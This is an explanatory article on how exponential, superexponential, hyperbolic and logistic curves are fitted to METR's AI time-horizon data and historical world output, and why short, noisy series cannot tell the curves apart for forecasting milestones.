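# Exponential, Superexponential, Hyperbolic and Logistic Curves in AI Forecasting

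## Growth curves and the data they are fitted to

A growth curve is a formula that gives the size of a quantity over time. Forecasters choose a type of curve, adjust it to fit past values closely, and extend it to estimate when the quantity will reach a milestone. For AI progress, the usual candidates are exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate; superexponential growth, whose percentage rate rises; hyperbolic growth, which speeds up so sharply that it reaches infinity at a finite date; and logistic growth, which levels off. Forecasters have to choose the type of curve, which statisticians call the functional form, before they start fitting, and the choice can change the forecast date by years.

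Forecasts from the same data can differ by years depending on the curve used. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimates a "time horizon" for each major AI model. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* extends this series with four curves that fit the existing data about equally well. On an exponential, the horizon reaches one month in September 2028. If the logarithm of the horizon instead grows as a power of time, the date is January 2028, and if it follows a quadratic, November 2027. These are average dates, each with a margin of several months either way. For a horizon of 125 years, the same three curves give July 2032, June 2030 and December 2029, so the gap between the earliest and latest dates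 grows from ten months to about two and a half years. The fourth curve, which is S-shaped with a ceiling, almost never reaches one month.

Published forecasts share this weakness. In a January note on the limits of its metric, METR (2026) observes that the AI Futures timelines model, a prominent forecast of AI automation, is highly sensitive to exactly how superexponential future growth will be. METR adds that there is little data on this.

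### How each curve grows

The curves differ in how the percentage growth rate changes as the quantity increases. Below, y is the quantity, t is time in years, and g is the growth rate, meaning the growth per year divided by y. The constant e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. The slope of a curve therefore shows its percentage growth rate, g. If the curve flattens, the growth rate is falling, even if the quantity still increases by more each year than it did the year before.

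Linear growth, y = a + b·t, adds a fixed amount every year. That amount is a shrinking share of the growing total (g = b/y), so the line flattens on a logarithmic scale.

Under exponential growth, g stays constant at r, whatever the size of y. The equation is y = a·e^(r·t), which plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time is also constant, at ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r.

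Growth is superexponential when the growth rate g rises, so that doubling times shrink and the line on a logarithmic scale bends upward. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* tests for this bend and finds it in world population up to 1970 and in world output up to 2000.

Many superexponential curves become enormous but have a finite value at every date. In one, the logarithm of y is quadratic in time, ln y = a + b·t + c·t² with c above zero, and g rises by the same number of percentage points each year. Another is the double exponential, ln y = a + b·e^(c·t), where g grows exponentially.

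Hyperbolic growth does reach infinity. Here g rises as a power of the quantity itself, g = k·y^p with p above zero, and solving that equation gives

y = C / (T − t)^(1/p)

where C depends on k and p, and T is the finite-time singularity, the date at which the denominator hits zero. On a logarithmic scale the curve bends up towards a vertical wall at T.

A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, while a double exponential stays finite at every date, because each doubling of y affects the growth rate g differently. Under a double exponential, each doubling adds a fixed amount to g, so successive doublings take roughly 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these times grows without limit. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling multiplies g by a fixed factor. With p = 1, the doublings take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into two years.

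Logistic growth starts out close to exponential, but g falls towards zero as y approaches a ceiling K: g = r·(1 − y/K). The equation is y = K / (1 + e^(−r·(t − m))). The date m is the inflection point, when y is half of K and the curve is steepest on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, the curve has no inflection point; it starts nearly straight and gradually levels off.

In the table below, every curve starts with a value of 1 and a growth rate of 10% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10. For the quadratic, g rises by one percentage point a year. For the double exponential, g itself grows at 10% a year, continuously compounded. For the hyperbolic curve, p is 1.

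| Curve | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| Logistic | 1.62 | 2.32 | 5.06 |
| Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | 1.87 | 3.69 | 54.6 |
| Double exponential | 1.91 | 4.30 | 595 |
| Hyperbolic | 2.00 | 10.0 | none (infinite in year 10) |

After five years the logistic and the exponential differ by less than 2%, far less than the measurement error in most of the data AI forecasters have.

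### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is based on a set of software tasks. The original set had 170 tasks, and the set has had 228 since January 2026. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. The longer ones take hours, such as rewriting a financial backtesting tool to run 30 times faster.

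METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and times their attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. AI models then attempt each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

The last step turns all of those results into one number per model. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures:

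P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β)

L is the length of the task in human time, and β controls how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives exactly one half. A model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore four times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is close to the real pattern, where Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter.

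This S-curve is also logistic, but it describes how a single model's success varies with task length, so it is not evidence about whether progress will level off over time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the horizon estimates don't use release dates. METR uses the dates only when it plots the horizons of successive models against time. The growth in the series is therefore an empirical finding, not a consequence of the formula.

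A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the AI can work unattended. The AI usually finishes them much faster. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and it does much better on some than on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

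The series runs from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The recent values are much less certain than the middle ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set includes few tasks that the newest models fail, and few of the long tasks have proper human timings. As of its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

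A forecast changes little if every horizon is wrong by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from the model o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is then about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. The date would slip by 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, and by another 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long. Errors in the human timings seem mostly to shift all the horizons by a similar factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about those timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

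Errors that affect early and late models differently are a bigger problem, because they change the slope and can add or remove a bend in the series. The January update, for example, lowered the horizons of two early GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

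### Gross world product

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services that the world produces in a year. AI forecasters use it because it is the longest record of human productive capacity, and because AI could plausibly cause its next acceleration. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), uses a series that runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

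The first figure is a population estimate, 4 million people, multiplied by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's value for bare subsistence. Until about 1800 most people lived close to that level, so changes in GWP before then mostly reflect changes in population. The population figures are rough. Ancient China and Rome took censuses, but scholars have to infer much of the rest. McEvedy and Jones, whose historical population figures are a standard source, wrote: "But we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The points are also unevenly spaced, with 5,000 years between the first two and nine between the last two.

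Roodman plots the series in three ways. On an ordinary scale, it looks flat for millennia and then nearly vertical. On a logarithmic scale, it still bends upward, and the best straight line, which would represent exponential growth, fits poorly. In the third chart, both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal axis shows the years remaining until 2047, the singularity date of Roodman's fitted model. A hyperbolic curve becomes a straight line on those axes, and the data lie close to one.

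### Fit and forecast

The standard way to fit a curve is least squares, which chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data points. METR fits its trend this way to the logarithm of the horizon, with the release date as the only input.

Taking the logarithm first makes equal percentage errors count equally in the fit. In plain minutes, the newest models would largely determine the curve and the oldest would barely affect it. A curve that missed o3's 110 minutes by 10% would be off by 11 minutes, which squares to 121. A curve that put GPT-2 at 200 seconds instead of two, a hundredfold error, would be off by about 3.3 minutes, which squares to 11.

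R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for their exponential, which has two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate.

Adding parameters can always raise that score. The quadratic in the logarithm has one more parameter than the exponential, c, and becomes the exponential when c is zero, so the best quadratic can never fit worse than the best exponential. It will nearly always fit a little better, because real data are noisy and c can bend the curve towards the noise. A polynomial with twelve parameters will pass exactly through any twelve points with different dates, but its path beyond the last point will usually be absurd. Kwa and colleagues had twelve frontier models to fit, and gave this as their reason for using only two parameters.

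A fairer comparison scores each curve on data that was not used to fit it. The reanalysis of METR's data does this by estimating how well each curve would predict individual results left out of the fit. Its curves have between two and four parameters and have similar scores, so the extra parameters did little to improve prediction.

Even that only tests predictions within the period that the data cover. A forecast needs the curve to hold outside it, and a good fit is no guarantee of this. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) contains a striking case. A simple hyperbola fits world output from the year 1 to 1973 with an R² of 0.9956:

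G = 227,906.1 / (1987 − t)

with G in billions of 1990 dollars. Read as a forecast, the equation puts world output at $228 trillion in 1986, about three times what Roodman's series shows for 2019, and at infinity a year later.

Forecasts can also prove too low within months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extended the time-horizon trend to the end of the year. The long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and put a 20% chance on anything above about 40. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and by early March Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

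## The exponential as the default extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues set the pattern for extending the time-horizon series in 2025. They fitted an exponential to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 and carried it forward. With h for the horizon and t for the release date, the fitted line is

ln h = α + β·t

The slope β gives a doubling time of 207 days, so horizons grew about 3.4-fold each year. To estimate the margin of error, the team randomly resampled its data 10,000 times, repeating some tasks and attempts and omitting others, and refitted the line each time. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time.

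The paper's milestone is a horizon of one month, or 167 hours of work. That is roughly when new employees finish onboarding and start to produce economic value, and the team could not rule out that an AI at this level would transform society. The best model in the data, o3, was 6.5 doublings short of a month in April 2025. At 207 days each, those doublings would take 3.7 years and end in late 2028. The fitted line passes below o3, so the paper's central date is later, in mid-2029. The 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction puts the end at mid-2031.

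That interval is narrow because it assumes the trend stays exponential. Kwa and colleagues resampled the tasks, attempts and models, varied the settings of the analysis, and multiplied task lengths by random factors to imitate noise in the human timings, but they fitted an exponential each time. The interval therefore covers errors in the estimated growth rate but gives no weight to the chance that the rate will change, gradually or suddenly. They attribute most of their real uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to doubts about whether results on test tasks carry over to ordinary work.

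### The curves that METR rejected

The paper uses an exponential because linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly, as an appendix explains. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that each curve has two parameters and passes exactly through GPT-2, at two seconds in February 2019, and o3, at 110 minutes. The November 2023 version of GPT-4, which came between them, has a measured horizon of 8.6 minutes. The straight line gives 84 minutes for that model, the exponential about 17 minutes, and the simplest hyperbola, C / (T − t), nine seconds. To rise 3,300-fold in six years, the hyperbola has to stay almost flat until the end and then reach infinity within a day of o3's release.

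A hyperbola whose growth equation has a power p well below 1 would fit better, because the curve approaches an exponential as p approaches zero. But p would then be a third parameter to estimate, and Kwa and colleagues wanted no more than two. They left out the double exponential, which has the exponential as a limiting case, for the same reason.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" rejected the logistic curve because its early part looks like an exponential and nothing in the data pointed to a ceiling. At a tenth of its ceiling, a logistic curve still has 90% of its initial proportional growth rate, so a doubling time of 207 days would have lengthened only to 230, which is inside the confidence interval. The data available in 2025 therefore could not have excluded a ceiling of 18 hours, ten times o3's horizon, and models have since passed that level.

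Stochastic models that can grow to infinity, such as Roodman's model of world output, often produce very wide forecasts. Kwa and colleagues accepted that a long-range forecast may warrant such wide margins, but they discussed the causes of a change in trend without modelling them. Their R² of 0.96 or more is good evidence against a straight line and a simple hyperbola but weak evidence against a gentle bend, which they left out mainly for simplicity.

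### Errors in slope and in level

Under exponential growth, the date of a milestone H follows from a starting horizon h₀ at date t₀ and a doubling time d:

date = t₀ + d · log₂(H / h₀)

The wait for a given horizon is proportional to the doubling time but depends only logarithmically on the starting horizon. In METR's example with o1, doubling the doubling time therefore delays the date of a one-month horizon much more than halving the starting horizon does. Even if every horizon were ten times too high, the wait would grow by only 3.3 doublings, or two years.

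An error in the starting horizon matters more as the milestone gets closer. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which lengthens the wait by an eighth when eight doublings remain and by half when two remain. The longest horizons are also the least certain, so a forecast of a nearby milestone can depend as much on the latest model's measured horizon as on the trend.

### Why growth might be exponential

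A close fit does not explain why growth should stay exponential. One possible explanation is that the inputs to AI have grown exponentially and yielded steady returns. Suppose that every doubling of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, multiplies the horizon h by the same factor. Then h is proportional to C^a, where C is compute and a is a constant. If C grows exponentially at rate g, h grows exponentially at rate a·g.

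Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, estimated that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, or 2.0 to 2.3 doublings a year. With a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon doubles 1.8 times a year, so each doubling of compute went with about 0.8 doublings of horizon. This is only a correlation, because training methods and data also improved over those years. If the horizon is proportional to a product of powers of compute, algorithmic efficiency and data, its growth rate is a weighted sum of theirs, so it still grows exponentially as long as each input does.

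The explanation also implies that the exponential could end if growth in any of the inputs slowed or the returns changed. Kwa and colleagues doubted that compute could keep growing at the old pace for many more orders of magnitude, and expected slower compute growth to slow the trend somewhat. They also expected some upward pressure on the trend from training models to act as agents, which take many steps in sequence. This training could raise the growth rate permanently, or it could give a one-time boost that fades once developers have made the easy improvements.

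### The faster trend since 2024

The 2025 data already showed signs of a change. The horizon of o3 was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). A line fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025 gave an earlier date for a one-month horizon, around 2027. That fit used seven models, and Kwa and colleagues said the difference might be noise.

Later estimates showed even faster growth. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared doubling times in 2024 and in the first eight months of 2025 with the historical rate. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

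| Models covered | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2023 to early 2025, without the shortest tasks | 172 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | about 185 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2025, to August | about 135 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| Latest trend, November 2026 | about 110 days | Kinniment and colleagues |

The scale itself may account for some of the early speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, and had left it by the end of 2024, when o1 reached 39 minutes. Doubling times kept falling after that, so this effect cannot explain the later acceleration.

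Faster growth in hardware is not an obvious cause either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. Developers may have devoted more of that computing power to training or found ways to get more from each unit.

Kinniment and colleagues also found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed these tasks because those behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, as it noted in a February progress report (METR, 2026). Combining horizons from the old and new tasks into one trend is risky. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the older set in February 2026. Growth from 12 to 27 hours by November would be only 1.2 doublings in nine months, implying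 a doubling time of more than seven months. A change of tasks can thus hide an acceleration or, if the new tasks are easier, could create the appearance of one.

A one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings away from 27 hours. Reaching it would take nine and a half months at the latest rate and 18 months at the 2019–2025 rate. If the true current horizon is half as long, the faster forecast lengthens by 3.6 months, or more than a third.

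### A break or a bend

Doubling times may have fallen because growth switched from one exponential to a steeper one, which would look like two straight lines joined at a corner on a logarithmic scale. Or growth may be superexponential, in which case doubling times will keep shrinking. The table above isn't enough to tell which is right, because a fit to a period that includes a break gives a doubling time between the earlier and later ones. If doubling times fell abruptly from 207 to 110 days, a line fitted to evenly spaced data, half from before the break and half from after it, would give a doubling time of 144 days.

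Assuming shrinking doubling times instead of constant ones hardly changes the forecast for the one-month milestone. If every doubling from now on took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to one month of work in 8.7 months instead of 9.5. The difference is larger for a horizon of 125 years of work, which would take about four years to reach with constant doubling times and two and a quarter with shrinking ones.

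Statisticians look for breaks with change-point tests. The simplest version adds one term to the exponential:

ln h = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The growth rate is b before the date τ and b + c after it. The analyst tries every plausible τ, fits the line each time, and keeps the date with the smallest squared error. Some date will always improve the fit, even if the true trend never changed, so the test has to account for the fact that the analyst tried many dates and kept the best. One way is to generate thousands of artificial series that follow a single line plus noise, find the best break in each, and count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

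A quicker method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalizes extra parameters:

BIC = n·ln(RSS / n) + k·ln n

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The curve with the lowest score is preferred. A break adds two parameters, c and τ, which increases the penalty by about 5 for the 12 models in METR's 2025 paper. To lower the score, the break has to reduce RSS by at least 34%.

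Even a break that passes a statistical test does not prove that the trend changed suddenly. Two straight lines fit a smooth curve better than one, so an analyst who compares only a straight line with a broken one will often find a "break" in a trend that curves gradually.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also found a break in METR's time horizons, which grew 40% faster from October 2024. Both breaks are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The break in the index came five months before that release, which suggests that the data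 can date such breaks only roughly.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) directly compares abrupt changes in trend with gradual curvature. It tests eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. To test how well the curves forecast, rather than how well they fit the whole series, the team fitted them to the earliest models on each measure, predicted the next six months of results, then added one more model and repeated the process.

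On three of the measures, the best predictor was two independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

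This is the best evidence for a break, but Epoch AI assigned the models to the two lines in advance, using knowledge of how developers had trained them, whereas the other curves were based only on dates. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

Whether progress has looked steady since the supposed break depends on which model the count starts with. Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year. Its data fit this if the count starts with o1-mini. The index rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But if the count starts with o1, three months after o1-mini, the first figure drops to 11.5 and progress seems to have sped up again.

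The frontier also combines several companies, which can make sudden changes look like a gradual one. In a later comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single break. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's trend was close to straight before and after. On this reading, Anthropic accelerated because it got the same gain from reasoning training that OpenAI had a year earlier.

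METR explains Anthropic's case differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these findings.

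The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A new training method raises the rate once, and the effect may fade, because developers can expand a small training stage faster than their total budget only until it takes up much of that budget. If AI systems are speeding up the research that improves them, the rate should keep rising.

A more recent break shows that the answer can also depend on the measure. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two line segments to these data and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. The Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet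 och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the speedup ranges from four to ten times depending on how METR fits the trend, and that the ECI has no matching break.

The reverse seems to have happened with reasoning models. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan adds that large-scale reinforcement learning raised the ECI a great deal but left the loss almost unchanged.

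## Why a short series cannot tell the curves apart

Curves that eventually diverge widely can stay so close for a few years that measurement error hides the difference between them. In METR's series, the error in a single time-horizon estimate is often larger than that difference.

### How far a logistic falls below an exponential

The logistic curve, y = K / (1 + e^(−r·(t − m))), starts out close to an exponential. Long before the inflection point m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve nearly matches

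E = K·e^(r·(t − m))

Writing the logistic in terms of this exponential gives y = E / (1 + E/K), which rearranges to

(E − y) / E = y / K

The fraction by which a logistic curve falls short of its early exponential equals the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached. The curve is therefore 10% below the exponential at a tenth of its ceiling, and only a factor of two below at the inflection point. It isn't a factor of ten below until it reaches 90% of its ceiling.

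In practice the gap is even harder to see, because forecasters don't know the early exponential and have to fit one to all the data. For example, evenly spaced, error-free points might follow a logistic from a thousandth of its ceiling to half of it, a 500-fold increase. The best-fitting exponential grows slightly more slowly than the early one and misses the points by at most a factor of 1.4.

METR said that the error on a horizon was usually about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. Cotra's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than a factor of ten. If horizons had a ceiling of 100 hours and Opus 4.6 was exactly at its estimated 12 hours, an exponential continuing the early trend would have predicted 13.6 hours. With a ceiling of only 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would be at the inflection point and the exponential would have predicted 24 hours,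 which is still well inside the interval.

The same equation shows why estimates of the ceiling are unstable. A shortfall of 10% implies a ceiling ten times the current level, a shortfall of 5% implies one twenty times that level, and no shortfall implies no ceiling. METR gives this as a reason not to fit a logistic curve to its series, because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is available.

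### Five doublings of superexponential growth

Superexponential growth can be just as hard to spot. Suppose that a quantity takes 7 months to double and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

7 · (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 70 · (1 − 0.9^n) months

Five doublings take 28.7 months. An exponential with the same start and end points doubles every 5.7 months.

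| Doublings completed | Month on the superexponential | Month on the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| 10 | 45.6 | 57.3 |
| 15 | 55.6 | 86.0 |
| 20 | 61.5 | 114.7 |
| Infinitely many | 70 | never |

The two curves stay within a factor of 1.26 of each other during the first five doublings, a 32-fold increase. The gap is widest around month 16, when the exponential is higher. Lowering the whole exponential by half of that gap would keep it within 12% of the other curve throughout. But the exponential reaches its fifteenth doubling 30 months after the superexponential does, and by then the superexponential has already reached infinity.

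### Errors that look like a bend

Averaging over many models reduces random errors, but not errors that affect mainly the newest ones, and these can create or hide a bend.

METR examined several such errors in March 2026. One comes from the S-curve that METR fits to each model's successes and failures. Models occasionally fail very short tasks, which flattens the curve and can push the 50% horizon up. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this raised its success rate. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

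Errors in the human timings also matter more at the top of the range. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks recorded as longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

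The choice of tasks can have a similar effect. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. A drop of 30% or 40% in only the latest horizons would look like a logistic curve at 30% or 40% of its ceiling. A forecaster could therefore add or remove an apparent plateau with a defensible choice of analysis.

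An apparent acceleration can also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the doubling time for the whole series stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Growth since 2023 was 18% faster than over the whole period on the old tasks, and 50% faster on the new ones.

### A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data

METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend to the horizons. A reanalysis by Moss (2026), *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, does both at once, so uncertainty about the horizons carries over into the forecast. The method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, and updates it with the data to get the posterior.

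Moss uses item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. In this version each AI has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(θ − b)))

A task's average difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans, but tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

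Ability consists of a smooth trend over release dates plus a separate deviation for each AI, since models released on the same day need not be equally good. Because difficulty follows the logarithm of human time, a straight line in ability produces an exponential in the horizon. Moss tried four shapes for the trend:

- The linear shape has two parameters and makes the horizon grow exponentially.
- The quadratic has three and lets growth speed up.
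- The power law also has three. Ability grows as a power of time, so the horizon can grow faster or slower than exponentially, depending on the exponent.
- The saturating shape has four and gives ability an S-curve with a ceiling. Since it applies to ability rather than to the horizon itself, the horizon can grow superexponentially at first and still level off later.

All four curves fit the data, which ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about equally well. Their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the actual result, were all 0.067 to three decimal places. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit were within about 6 points of one another.

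The forecasts were much further apart:

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon, average date | 95% interval | 125-year horizon, average date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
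| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

Going from one month to 125 years requires 10.6 doublings. These take 46 months under the linear shape, with a doubling time of about 4.3 months, and 25 months under the quadratic. Like METR's interval, each of these estimates assumes a particular curve shape. Moss considers the intervals too narrow even for a given shape, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

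The power law fitted to the data had an exponent above one, so within that family, growth slower than exponential was unlikely. This does not rule out a plateau, because a power law cannot speed up first and level off later, as a saturating curve can.

Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. The posterior for the date of the singularity hardly differed from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. Any singularity date reported from this fit would mostly reflect the prior.

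The choice of curve shape affected the forecast more than the choice of reliability measure. Moss calculated 80% horizons both for a task of average difficulty for its length and for a task picked at random. The second horizon was roughly ten times shorter, because unusually hard tasks pull down the average success rate. Switching from the first measure to the second delayed the 125-year date by 20 months on the linear shape and 10 months on the quadratic. Switching from the quadratic shape to the linear delayed it by 34 months on the first measure and 44 months on the second.

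Moss first said that METR's published 80% horizons were of the first kind and therefore far too long. METR staff replied that their method was closer to the second, and Moss withdrew the description. A statistician who works with METR had also built a Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons for leading AI models about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. The dispute does not affect the 50% forecasts in the table.

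Thomas Kwa of METR raised a different objection, that Moss had left out the early models. METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and Kwa expected the more strongly curved shapes to fit the early data badly. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the full period best.

Moss then refitted all four shapes to the data from every available model. The scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points, so the early data did not settle which shape fits best. The longer series also has a kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, that all four smooth curves struggle to follow. Moss preferred the shorter series for forecasting, partly because of this kink.

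Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, followed this up by adding uncertainty about the human times and fitting two straight lines with a break. The best break came in early 2024, and the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. Korenblit also blended the two versions, using the weights that best predicted held-out results. The broken line received 64% and the single line 36%, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

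A break in the trend would give a different forecast from any of Moss's accelerating curves. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, describes growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues still found tenfold growth.

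### What predictive scores measure

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), like the BIC, is a score that penalizes extra parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted curve assigns to the observed data, and k is again the number of parameters. AIC estimates how well the curve would predict another set of data from the same source and period.

Leave-one-out scoring estimates more directly how well a model predicts results it was not fitted to. The analyst removes one result, fits the model to the rest, records the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the missing result, and repeats this for every result. The score is the sum of these logarithms. Software can usually approximate it without refitting the model for each result.

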